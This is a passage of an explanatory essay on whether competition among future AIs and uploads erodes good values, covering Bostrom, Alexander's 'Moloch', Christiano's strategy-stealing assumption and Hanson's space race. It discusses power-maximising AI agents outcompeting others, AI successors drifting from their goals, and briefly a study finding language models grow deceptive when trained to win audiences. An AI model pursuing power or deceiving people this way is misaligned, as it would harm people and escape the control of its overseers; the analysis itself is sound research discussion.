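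Helping people is useful insurance for AI systems only while people can tell which systems have helped them and the systems cannot repair themselves. As the AI population grows, there may also be too little human help to go around. People may stop checking which systems helped, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even where some helpfulness survives, Lo and Zhao find that it may be too little to keep the human population from declining. So competition does not always eliminate kindness that uses up a system's resources, but in this model such kindness lasts only while someone can and will reward it.

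### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom's "eudaemonic agents" are those who stay conscious and keep interests beyond work. Rivals could outcompete them by taking their resources until no eudaemonic agents were left, or just by growing faster. In the second case, the eudaemonic agents might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the population and its wealth kept falling. Alder, the delivery firm whose capital grew while its share shrank, was in this position.

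Bostrom doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property forever, but he considers the outcome a disaster even if it could. The faster-growing agents would consume space, sunlight and matter that others could have used for better lives. He measures the loss by the total resources that eudaemonic agents could have had. He says that unconscious robots that own property might even do good on balance, if they created enough extra wealth to leave conscious beings better off despite their smaller share.

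Whether this second outcome is a disaster depends on one's ethics. It is if good lives that never come to exist count as a great loss, but someone who cares mainly about those who do exist might be content with a safe and growing minority. Bostrom claims only that nobody can rule these outcomes out, and his proposal for a single world authority depends on their being the default.

### Does consciousness come with intelligence?

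The main objection is that selection might not be able to remove consciousness without also removing intelligence. The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks intelligence could survive without it. In a 2016 essay, republished in Nautilus as *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), she points out that people need conscious attention mostly for new and difficult tasks. An experienced driver on a familiar road hardly needs it, and a superintelligence might find every task just as routine. Companies might also avoid building conscious machines for fear of being accused of slavery.

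In *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) replied that such a mind would never run out of new problems, because its rivals would keep creating them. Being slightly cleverer than a superintelligent opponent is an advantage, and he sees no upper limit to this contest. A large system also needs to share information widely among its parts to act coherently, and several leading theories link such sharing to consciousness. On Schwitzgebel's view, the competition that worries Bostrom would help keep minds conscious.

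*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind and several universities, observes that a generally intelligent system must notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation, judge which of its skills apply and check whether its approach is working. This requires models of the world and of itself, which many theories also count as signs of consciousness.

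Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that trained language models develop a core in their middle layers where many components jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. Removing this core damages performance far more than removing other parts of similar size. The human brain has a comparable core, which loses much of its ability to integrate information under anaesthesia.

The evidence links this architecture to intelligence more strongly than to consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that scientists built theories of consciousness by studying humans, who are both intelligent and conscious, so the supposed signs of consciousness may only be signs of intelligence. In one illustration, which uses a generous reading of the evidence about current language models, changing only the weight given to different theories moves the estimated probability of consciousness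 from about 10 per cent to 79 per cent.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that machines can do without one component of consciousness, the ability to tell the present moment from memory and imagination. An animal that imagines a predator uses much of the same brain circuitry as one that sees a predator, so it may panic at its own thoughts unless it keeps track of what is real and present. Engineers can build a planning machine without those inherited reflexes. The paper takes no position on whether this kind of awareness feels like anything.

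Outward behaviour may not settle whether such minds are conscious, either. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that people should presume sophisticated aliens to be conscious, because otherwise humans would be implausibly lucky to be conscious themselves. They do not presume this of machines designed to mimic the signs of consciousness. The distant descendants of today's AI systems, shaped by generations of competition for work, would be hard to place in either group.

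If consciousness does come with general intelligence, the mindless scenario becomes less likely but remains possible. An arithmetic module doesn't have to detect unfamiliar situations, so most of the economy could consist of narrow parts that feel nothing. These parts would still need to be coordinated, and if that takes general intelligence, the coordinators would be conscious, though there might be very few of them. The whole network might also be conscious. Schwitzgebel has argued elsewhere that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

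The objection doesn't affect the scenario of joyless work, which assumes that the workers are conscious. Minds with richer lives could also still shrink to a tiny share of all minds. Chandaria and colleagues report a growing view among neuroscientists that the oldest form of consciousness may be the feeling that things are going well or badly, and they suggest that such signals help a mind respond to new situations. If so, competition might preserve both pleasure and suffering, in whatever proportion made the best workers. Bostrom's remarks about happy employees give some reason to hope for more pleasure than suffering, but nobody has shown that contented minds would outwork frightened ones.

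## What does Scott Alexander's "Moloch" essay argue, and where is it weak?

Hanson and Bostrom wrote about uploads, which do not yet exist. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) argued that much the same process is already at work in fisheries, clothing factories and parliaments, and that technology will remove whatever has kept it mild. He published the essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. It often reads like a sermon and mixes game theory with lines from Ginsberg's "Howl", but the argument does not depend on the poetry.

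The essay rests on one principle. When a group is competing for something, which Alexander calls X, a chance arises to get more X by giving up something else the competitors value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest die out. Once every survivor has made the trade, nobody is ahead and the sacrificed value is gone. The process then repeats until there is nothing left to trade away. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap.

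The principle holds only if the sacrifice makes a competitor stronger, those who refuse it lose their place, and the competitors cannot enforce an agreement to stop. Most of the essay's critics argue that one of these conditions is uncommon.

### Rats and fish farms

A few rats reach an island full of food. Life is easy, and some of them make art. Each couple has a dozen young, so the population soon reaches ten thousand, the most the island can feed. From then on, part of every generation dies. One sect gives up art to spend the time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its young die.

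Alexander gives no rate, but suppose the sect starts as 1 per cent of the population and leaves 5 per cent more surviving young in each generation than the artists. After a hundred generations it makes up 57 per cent of the rats, and after two hundred it makes up over 99 per cent. After three hundred, the expected number of artists is below one. The island still holds ten thousand rats, and they are as hungry as before. By the same arithmetic, a sect that practises cannibalism spreads if that helps it survive, while a sect that limits its litters or rations the island's nuts becomes a smaller share of the population.

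Alexander's market example, taken from one of his earlier essays, is a lake with a thousand fish farms. José Luis Ricón goes through the figures in his reply on the blog Nintil, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm, itself included, $1 a month. If all thousand farms pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm has one, each earns $700.

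An owner who removes the filter saves $300 and loses $1 from the extra pollution, whatever the other owners do. The first to remove it earns $999 while the rest earn $699. Others follow, because each of them also gains $299. Once more than 300 farms are polluting, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they all had with filters, but any owner who put the filter back would lose another $299. When every farm is polluting, they all earn nothing again.

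The farmers could escape with a binding rule, and all of them would vote for it. The rats who have given up art don't have that reason to want a rule, because their numbers are growing. Carlsmith's complaint about confusing negative-sum competition with selection is fair here, since Alexander lists both examples together and draws the same moral from them.

### Ruin and stagnation

The first ten of the list's fourteen examples include arms races, cancer, the spread of farming, and families who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools. In Alexander's account, competition in these cases is so intense that anyone who holds on to the threatened value drops out.

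The last four are education, science, corporate subsidies and the US Congress. In these, some outside force, usually social stigma, limits competition. The systems still work fairly well, but nobody inside them can improve them. A scientist who adopts stricter statistics gets fewer striking results, and a journal that prints negative findings looks duller than its rivals, so each waits for the others to change first. In the polls Alexander quotes, 9 per cent of Americans liked Congress, but among those who knew who their own representative was, 62 per cent approved of that person. Representatives win elections by serving their district, even at the expense of the rest of the country.

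Only the ten intense cases could support a forecast of ruin, because a milder problem, such as a badly run Congress, can stay equally bad for a century. The milder cases may also be easier to fix than Alexander suggests. One reader pointed out that scientists can praise colleagues who are a little stricter than average and criticise those who are laxer. They would sacrifice almost nothing by doing this and wouldn't need to agree on it first, and it would slowly raise the standard of the field.

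### What holds competition back

Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already reduced people to subsistence, and he thinks technology threatens all of them.

One is that resources are plentiful for now. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, until they multiply and finish it. Alexander thinks humanity is in a similar period of plenty, which Hanson calls the "dream time", when people can still pursue art and philosophy without risking their survival. Minds that can be copied as easily as programs would use up the surplus, as the copies of Hanson's lawyer did.

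People's physical needs also limit how much work a competitor can force from them. A slave owner who withholds food and sleep soon gets less work. Alexander cites John Moes, a historian of slavery, who found that ancient slave owners often paid wages and let slaves buy their freedom, because an owner cannot easily tell whether a skilled slave is slacking. Moes also argued that the crueller system of the American South was probably inefficient. Ricón answers that most specialists now think it was efficient. If so, physical needs protect people less than Alexander supposed. Technology could weaken that protection further, since stimulants can replace sleep, satellite trackers can replace guards, and robots need neither food nor rest.

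Competition also does good when competitors win by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please American drinkers and offer wages that Ethiopian workers will accept. But suppose the owner finds a pesticide that raises the yield and makes customers ill without their knowing why, a baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, or somebody invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than people can. In each case, the plantation can profit while ignoring the interests of people it used to have to satisfy. Alexander expects machines to replace one group of workers after another, until businesses need most people neither as workers nor as customers. He fears something similar in politics, where better propaganda would let parties win votes without governing well. Ricón is less worried about propaganda, because false beliefs have tended to lose support in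 the long run.

Alexander thinks coordination is the only one of the four that could last. It needs an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments provide both, as do guilds, schools, religions and groups of friends on a smaller scale. The internet helps people organise, but it also gives them ways to trade that no authority can trace or stop. A superintelligence would by definition hold more than half the world's power, so no coalition could make it keep a bargain.

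Alexander shows that technology could weaken each restraint, but not that it will do so faster than it creates new restraints. He also concedes that it could greatly improve coordination. His case about the first three restraints is strongest where copying is cheap and machines can do all the work, the same assumptions Hanson's economy needed.

### Can a king stand outside the competition?

People who enforce rules compete too, for votes, jobs and status. Alexander therefore considers absolute monarchy, and thinks its critics have been unfair. A king has already won every competition, so he is an "unincentivized incentivizer" who can set other people's incentives without being subject to any. Alexander admits that everybody then depends on the whims of one man, who may be someone like Stalin.

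Several readers replied that no such king has ever existed. A ruler needs generals to follow orders and officials to collect taxes, and must keep them loyal or lose the throne to someone who will. On this view, a dictator differs from an elected president mainly in having fewer people to satisfy. One reader concluded that dictators are often terrible because of their incentives rather than bad luck.

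Ricón adds that kings compete with other kings. A small monarchy next to a country with very low taxes has to cut its own taxes or lose businesses, unless its ruler cares about something more than money. Alexander makes much the same point against writers who hoped to isolate one well-ordered country. He argues that foreign armies, ideas and products would get in anyway. His answer was a "Gardener" with power over the whole universe, probably a superintelligence that shares human values. Ricón's objection therefore does not refute Alexander's proposal, but it means that monarchy is not evidence that anything like it has worked.

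### Would a little kindness be enough?

Ricón mainly objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and argues that if they were 95 rather than 100 per cent selfish, that would be enough to escape most traps.

Early in the essay, Alexander imagines a country where everybody must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the system, but it survives because everyone expects everyone else to obey. Ricón thinks it would collapse because somebody would tell their family over dinner that the rule is absurd, the family would agree rather than kill a relative, and the news would spread from friend to friend. He also cites research in which prisoners playing the prisoner's dilemma often cooperated, although the textbook prediction is that they would betray each other.

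For the fish farms, Ricón proposes a contract that takes effect only once all thousand owners have signed, so no owner can end up paying for a filter while others pollute. After that, a court would fine anyone who removes a filter, and any fine above $299 a month would make cheating a loss. One owner could still refuse to sign unless paid. If he demanded $100 a month from each of the others, they would earn $600 each and he would earn $100,600. Ricón replies that a court would have to decide whether the holdout had the right to pollute in the first place.

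This is a good answer to the claim that only a government's direct orders can save the lake. But a court that can impose fines is an enforcement mechanism, so Ricón's solution still relies on Alexander's fourth restraint. Ricón and Alexander differ over how much people can arrange for themselves. A commenter on Ricón's post gave the example of the fishers of Port Lameron Harbour, who treat eleven miles of coast as their own. The fishers made that rule themselves, and they defend the territory against outsiders.

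Kindness helps the rats much less. Selection does not require anyone to be selfish, and a sect that has fewer young out of concern for the others shrinks. Ricón suggests that rats could agree on limits and punish those who break them, or divide the island into private plots so that a careful sect keeps what it saves. Either would work as long as the rats respected the rules, but respect for rules is another value that a sect might gain by dropping. He argues that people are mostly safe from Moloch until uploads and superintelligence arrive, and he leaves those as unsolved problems.

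He has some data about the present. He says that if countries had to match each other's lowest standards, the whole world would look like Hong Kong. The research he cites found no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, though there is some evidence of one in laws protecting employees.

### Why does so much survive?

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that most turn out better than the argument predicts. Poison does not regularly turn up in coffee. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, most countries spend a stable and moderate share of their income on weapons, and almost no cells in a human body are cancerous.

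Mowshowitz argues that pessimists implicitly assume perfect competition, meaning a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete information, no transport costs and nothing to stop new firms from entering. Prices in such a market fall to the cost of producing one more unit. Under these conditions, a bakery that paid its staff 2 per cent more than it had to would go out of business. In a real town it survives because some customers live nearby and others like the bread. Mowshowitz also suggests that people often give up what they value because they want others to see them do it, even though the sacrifice gains them nothing. He says he has not yet justified this claim. If it is true, many apparent traps are not cases of Alexander's principle.

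Survival so far is weaker evidence about the future, for the reasons Bostrom gave about past progress. Mowshowitz accepts this and writes that holding out from day to day will not work against an artificial general intelligence. He objects to people who talk as though that contest were already lost.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned in his post *Moloch* whether strong optimisation has to destroy everything it does not aim at. Suppose a political party has 100 hours to divide between its image and its policies, and an hour spent on image wins twice as many votes as an hour spent on policy. If votes simply add up, the party spends all 100 hours on image. But if it cannot win without a group of voters who insist on at least 20 hours of policy work, it will spend 80 hours on image and 20 on policy, and fiercer competition will not reduce the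 20. Armstrong calls these the "or" case and the "and" case. The distinction explains why some values last, but a value survives this way only while someone the competitors need insists on it, and nobody that Alexander's rats depend on insists on art.

Armstrong also thought that technology would spread information, which would help with the poisoned coffee because newspapers readily report on food that makes people ill. A reader replied that American food companies had successfully lobbied for laws against filming how they treat animals. Armstrong thought even the upload economy might need only a little coordination to turn out well. If the workers were unconscious modules, made without harming anyone, and humans and uploads owned them, it would be no worse than an economy that runs on machines today.

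### Alexander's later essays

Alexander later gave competition more credit. *The Goddess of Everything Else* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) is a fable in which one goddess orders all living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival lets them keep obeying but shows them that cells which join into bodies multiply faster than cells which fight, and later that packs outdo lone animals and civilisations outdo warring tribes. By the end, people have entirely lost the drive to conquer.

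Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020) argues that sacrificing everything for an immediate advantage is not always the way to win. In one example, animals can evolve an eye only by acquiring three parts in order. Each part requires 1 per cent more food, and none is any use without the others. Under perfect competition, an animal with one part always loses to its eyeless neighbours, so eyes never appear, even though an animal with all three would beat everything else. Eyes need some "slack", a term Alexander takes from Mowshowitz for freedom from competitive pressure, but they also need some competition, or they would never spread. Alexander's business example is the retailer Sears, whose chief executive made its departments trade with one another as if in a free market. On the account Alexander follows, this helped to ruin the company.

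No animal can give itself slack, because it would lose to competitors that did not. A group can give its members slack if it has shared rules, a way of punishing those who break them, and rival groups to compete with. Bodies have an immune system that kills cancerous cells, and universities give tenure so that good researchers can take on slow projects. Foxes have no shared rules, so they overbreed and starve. Selection between groups is not enough by itself. When scientists tried to breed restraint in insects by killing off any colony that grew too large, the insects evolved to eat each other's young.

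This is a real change from 2014, when Alexander treated coordination as something people must impose on competition from outside. The later view makes the future less bleak in one respect, because competition between groups can produce cooperation within them. But the rules that spread are those that make a group strong, whether or not its members like them. The cells of a body cooperate well largely because they share a genome, and a lineage of identical uploads would be in much the same position. Its copies might work together perfectly and still compete with other lineages as hard as Hanson expected. A civilisation that fills the whole world also has no rivals, so competition between groups can't select for good rules there.

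### What the name adds and what it hides

Alexander knew that no demon runs the world. He thought picturing the system as a person makes it obvious how little it behaves like one, since a person who hated the results would stop. The image helps readers who blame every evil on a villain see that a factory owner may pay badly because rivals would otherwise undercut him. One reader wrote that the essay had changed their view of the world, because so much of what is wrong turned out to be nobody's fault.

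Some of the bad outcomes Alexander describes are somebody's fault. Ricón observes that the companies that receive corporate subsidies and the people who work there support them, and that a sweatshop owner may not care about his workers. He also finds that Alexander uses one name for several different problems. Two of them have little in common with the example of rats starving on an island. People lose money in dollar auctions, where the losing bidder also has to pay, because they don't foresee where the bidding leads, and explaining it to them would prevent that. Las Vegas, where Alexander describes having his vision of Moloch, profits from a quirk in how human brains respond to rewards.

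Another reader complained that the essay leaves people unaware that economists have studied such problems for decades and have remedies for many of them, such as pollution taxes and private ownership of fisheries. Personifying these problems as a god makes it seem that another god is needed to defeat him, which is how Alexander ends the essay, even though a problem like a polluted lake calls for a contract or a tax.

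The name "Moloch" has spread much further than the essay's details. Armstrong wrote that his institute might study the subject under a duller title, "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". In May 2023, a blogger posted *Understanding Moloch* (Arkimedz, 2023) after hearing the word several times in a podcast conversation between Lex Fridman and the physicist Max Tegmark about the call to slow down AI development. That November, Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, discussed Moloch on another podcast, in *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (Clearer Thinking, 2023).

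By October 2025 the name Moloch had appeared in the title of a research paper. "Moloch's Bargain", by Batu El and James Zou, reported that language models become more deceptive when trained to win over an audience. In Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, the linguist Mark Liberman wondered why they had picked that god when the Bible has so many false ones. He found the answer through the paper's bibliography, which led him to Alexander and then to Ginsberg, who uses the name 39 times in the second part of "Howl".

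The meaning of "Moloch" has narrowed since the essay. Mogi's *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom* uses the word for strategies that are best for each competitor but harmful on a wider scale, and applies it to social media, nuclear weapons and the race to build AI. Splice Today's *The Many Faces of Moloch* defines it as destructive competition, or negative-sum games. These definitions fit the fish farms, where every owner would welcome a rule that bound them all, but not the rats, because the sect that gave up art was gaining from the competition and had no reason to want it stopped.

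## Must agents with good values lose to agents that want only growth?

The artistic rats in Alexander's story lost because they kept making art while the other sect looked for food. They could have stopped for a while, bred as fast as the sect, and taken up art again once they held a part of the island that nobody could take from them. Similarly, the owners of Alder, the delivery firm that paid out half its earnings, could have reinvested everything and taken their holidays later. On this view, good values don't put a competitor at a disadvantage until it starts using resources on them that it could have used to grow.

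The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave the idea its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that whatever an AI with bad goals could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much influence. The influence must be flexible, meaning that its holders can decide later what to use it for.

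The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, because an extra mark never hurts the player who made it.

If the assumption holds, shares of influence stay roughly constant. People who control 99 per cent of the world's resources when the competition begins will still control about 99 per cent when it ends, and can then use those resources for whatever they value.

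This does not require people to be good workers. Carlsmith thinks human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. An AI could likewise earn money and fight off rivals for someone whose own labour is worth nothing. Getting an AI to pursue the intended goals may take extra resources, but Carlsmith sets that aside and asks whether good values would still be a handicap if it took none.

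### Hanson's race between the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) had already modelled a competition that leaves little room for waiting, in which settlers spread from star to star. Their ships, called seeds, land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first owns the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

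The number of a colony's seeds that can be expected to land safely is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

where x is the distance they travel, v is their speed, and T is the time between one landing and the next. R is what the colony has accumulated by the time it launches, which grows the longer it waits. C is the cost of one more seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the dust and radiation on the way. At the front of the expansion, the strategy that wins is the one with the highest average speed of advance, x/T, that still keeps G at 1 or above.

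Suppose a colony waits until it can expect two of its seeds to arrive. A rival launches earlier, with fewer resources, and can expect only one to arrive, but sooner. If this happens in every generation, the rival's line pulls further ahead and reaches the empty stars first. Selection therefore removes any surplus, until each colony at the front has on average one surviving seed. The losses can be enormous. In one of Hanson's comparisons, a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating.

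Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up with the front instead of settling down. Surprisingly, given the paper's title, the model also predicts large quiet regions full of unused resources, because so few colonists stay behind to use them. These predictions assume that the settlers' values vary or can change, that colonies make their own decisions, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to dominate.

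Carlsmith treats this race as a standard example of negative-sum competition, since settlers who want the stars for some purpose would all prefer to go slower and waste less. Whether they manage to do so depends on politics, and Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the kind of settler that prevails depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

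No such agreement is possible with agents like Birch, which value expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith imagines such agents burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would sign a treaty against that, because it needs galaxies to make paperclips from, but a power-maximising agent would refuse.

### Spreading happiness costs little more than spreading

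Assadi traces the argument for patience to a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman imagined two civilisations setting out across the universe at about the same time, one hoping to fill it with happy lives and the other wanting only to expand. The first can travel as fast as the second until it reaches the most distant galaxies within range, then turn to making happy lives.

The only extra thing its probes would have to carry is the instructions for what to do at the end. Any probe needs a huge store of software and star maps, so Shulman guessed the instructions might add a billionth to that store and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the happy civilisation would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would make far more difference.

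The race to settle space is finite because the universe is expanding, which leaves only galaxies within a few billion light-years reachable. A tiny handicap that would be fatal in an endless race therefore need not be fatal in this one. Burning resources for speed also becomes less worthwhile as the reachable universe fills up, and nobody who wants to use the stars has reason to burn the last ones. Shulman added that digital probes can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their goals would mutate far less than genes do.

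Selection might also have very few generations in which to act. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which gives selection many generations to work with. But *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument by Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a single solar system has enough matter and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send the copies to the stars around it. A civilisation that expanded this way would cross between galaxies only once. *Space races* cautions, however, that this kind of long-range plan is not designed for speed, so competition might push settlers towards a different one.

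Shulman's argument protects the happy civilisation's share, but it may not protect its prospects. If the fastest way to travel is to burn nearly everything along the way, the happy civilisation must do that too, and it ends up with half of the little that remains. Shulman expected early burning to capture more resources than it used up. That seems right for an ordinary speed boost, but less so if rivals are willing to burn a galaxy for a 1 per cent gain. In the discussion below Christiano's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai separated two claims that he thought people, sometimes including himself, were mixing up: that good agents can gain as much influence as their rivals, and the stronger claim that having this influence would lead to an acceptable outcome.

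In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano rejected the idea that the world would slide into cut-throat competition and lose its empathy, and said he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. Hanson's forecast that selection favours patient minds gives this some support. Someone who cares equally about people in every century has no reason to spend now instead of later, whereas someone who wants money for their own pleasure usually does. If selection favours people who save, it may therefore favour altruists. *Should we expect the future to be good* replies that even if people with good values did gain outsized influence, it is unclear whether they could make the future go well, because so many unknown factors will shape it.

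### How much does a small cost matter?

Nearly all values slow an agent's growth at least a little, so it matters by how much. Suppose agents with good values start with 99 per cent of all wealth. Each time their rivals' wealth doubles, their own is multiplied by only 2k, where k is a little less than 1. After n doublings, they have 99 × kⁿ times as much wealth as their rivals. The two sides have equal wealth when kⁿ = 1/99.

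If k is 0.8, this takes about 21 doublings. At the world economy's recent growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, that is roughly five centuries. In Hanson's machine economy, which doubles every eighteen months, it is a little over thirty years. Alder paid out half its earnings, which gives a k of about 0.71. Even if Alder had started with 99 per cent of the market, Birch would have caught up within a century.

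If k is 0.98, the rivals need about 227 doublings to draw level, which means their wealth would have to grow by a factor of about 10^68. That much growth may not be possible. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts of power. If settlers reached 10^21 stars as bright as the Sun, they could collect about 2 × 10^34 times as much. If wealth grew in step with energy, that would allow roughly 115 doublings, and the good agents would still hold about 90 per cent of all wealth when growth ended. Better technology would add more doublings, but for the rivals to draw level, it would have to make each unit of energy about 10^34 times as valuable.

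A loss that happens only once does much less damage to good agents. If they started with 99 per cent of all wealth and lost half of it once, they would still have 98 per cent of what was left. Christiano thinks that if good agents care less about the distant future, their rivals might gain a one-time advantage of this kind, but the competition would work the same way afterwards. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of what the universe has to offer. He has a point if good agents are very impatient, because spending 99 per cent of their wealth at the start would leave them about level with their rivals.

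### Costs that come back

Carlsmith lists several disadvantages that agents with good values might face again at every step. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal is at a disadvantage whenever a rival can gain by doing these things. Agents that must protect frail human bodies have a weak point that others lack. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. A competitor that never asks whether it is doing something terrible can act while a more careful one is still thinking, even if the less careful one would be appalled by its own conduct on reflection.

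The most effective strategy might also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. A good agent could copy it, but would then cause the harm it wanted to prevent. A common reply is that free societies have done better than dictatorships. Carlsmith thinks this evidence is limited, because it covers about a hundred years and only a few of the political systems that could exist.

The need to preserve its values may be the hardest disadvantage for an agent with good values to avoid. Spending later works only if the eventual spender still has the same values. Over a long competition, an AI would have to redesign itself or build successors many times, and check each new design before trusting it with power. An agent that wants its successors to have power, whatever they value, can skip most of this work and try riskier designs. Shulman's error correction does not fully solve the problem, since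 it can verify that a copy matches the original but not that a new, smarter mind will have the same goals.

The careless approach has sometimes worked in human history. Some countries founded colonies that later broke away and became powerful, spreading the parent country's influence. Complete carelessness would also fail, because an agent's influence does not last if its descendants have nothing in common with it. Selection would probably favor a middle degree of care, which might be too little to keep any particular goal intact.

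In that case, values and competition would never fully "decouple". An AI built to compete for thousands of years and then serve human values would be at a disadvantage against rivals that let their goals drift. An AI devoted to paperclips would face the same disadvantage, so the future might belong to minds whose goals change, more like an alien species than a machine with one fixed purpose. The pressure to let goals drift should be strongest where there is new territory or technology to seize, because reckless agents have the most to gain there.

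People can also make poor use of the AI that works for them. Dai argued that an AI which defers to its users' short-term wishes will inherit their mistakes, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant wishes such as making money and keeping control of it, which leave the AI free to work out how. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

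Carlsmith admits that his case is a little unfair, because he can choose the rival. The assumption holds without exception only if no possible set of values has any advantage over good ones, which would be surprising. The process that creates real competitors may never produce the ones he worries about. There is also no single ranking of competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

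He still thinks the assumption may well fail in important ways, and the case that worries him most is power-maximising agents. He is less sure how bad a world run by them would be. They would have to build spaceships and keep getting cleverer, and they might form a varied, changing ecosystem instead of filling the universe with copies of one thing. He suggests that people might feel about this world roughly as they now feel about nature, which some admire and others find horrifying. But he thinks it could plausibly be really bad, so nobody should simply let it happen.

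### When there is nothing left to settle

Selection can continue after growth has stopped if agents can take each other's property. Suppose the good agents hold 90 per cent of all resources when expansion ends, and rivals who spend everything on weapons seize 1 per cent of the good agents' holdings every century. After about 6,900 years, the good agents would hold only 45 per cent. To prevent this, they would have to spend on weapons too, and they might never get to enjoy what they had saved.

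The plan to enjoy things later depends on whether defence is easier than attack. There is a reasonable case that defence will be easier in space, because the distances are so great that an attacker might have to send far more resources than the defender needs to hold what it has. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80 per cent, and concluded that leaving power-maximising agents unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. Another objected that the most efficient structures in space may be large and slow to move, which would make them easy targets. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about how such wars would go.

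In Assadi's historical example of safety through isolation, foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, could keep their way of life because no farmers had ships that could reach them. The expansion of the universe may protect groups of galaxies in the same way, by carrying them too far apart for anything to travel between them. But that is tens of billions of years away, and people would have to give up a great deal in the meantime.

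A strong advantage for defence is one of three things that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen. The others are a world government and strong coordination among many independent powers. If nothing else could prevent it, the chance of such a future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

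Someone who gives each safeguard a 50 per cent chance of working, supposing the earlier ones have failed, must accept at least a 12.5 per cent probability of an evolutionary future. Raising each chance to 70 per cent lowers that minimum to 2.7 per cent. Assadi would reduce these figures to allow for the possibility that humanity dies out first, and does not endorse any particular estimate. The formula shows how confident someone must be about politics or military technology to dismiss the worry, but it does not address whether an evolutionary future would be bad.

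Assadi also explains why competition may look weaker at present than it is. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hold back their economies. Such policies can survive while technology changes quickly, because the most competitive way of running a country at one level of technology doesn't have time to spread before the next level arrives. If technology stops advancing, there will be enough time for selection to work. Good agents could then no longer be outgrown once growth ends, but they would be exposed to slower kinds of competition.

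### Can competition produce good values?

Humans are the product of harsh Malthusian competition, and they care about love and fairness. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge takes this as evidence of a flaw in the claim that competition strips such values away.

Millidge begins with the many species of plankton, which coexist even though they compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. No single best species replaces the others because when one becomes very common, others gain by evolving to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. This effect, called frequency-dependent selection, could also protect a world of many AIs from a single all-consuming strategy, although variety alone would not make any of those AIs kind.

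Millidge argues that kindness comes from cooperation. As in Alexander's fable of the two goddesses, groups that work together win, so selection favours affection between allies and anger at those who cheat. Millidge disagrees with Alexander's view that good things need some slack, arguing that without competitive pressure, creatures mostly drift into strange and useless forms.

A standard example from game theory shows when cooperation is the better strategy. Suppose two traders each earn 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 5. If they meet only once, cheating earns more. But if the partner would never trust a cheat again, a cheat earns 5 once and 1 in each later deal, instead of 3 every time. Honesty then earns at least as much as cheating, on average, if the chance of another deal after each one is at least one half.

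Cooperation in this example depends on the traders remembering each other and on each being able to hurt the other by withdrawing trust. Millidge adds that many agents need to have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. The agents must also be unable to calculate every consequence of their actions. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because working out the consequences of each possible theft would take too long.

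AIs would meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could have longer memories, exchange thoughts directly and perhaps inspect each other's minds for signs of deceit, which would make cooperation easier. But an AI that can easily calculate whether it would benefit from each betrayal does not need a sense of honour. AIs might also merge, leaving fewer separate agents to trade or form coalitions.

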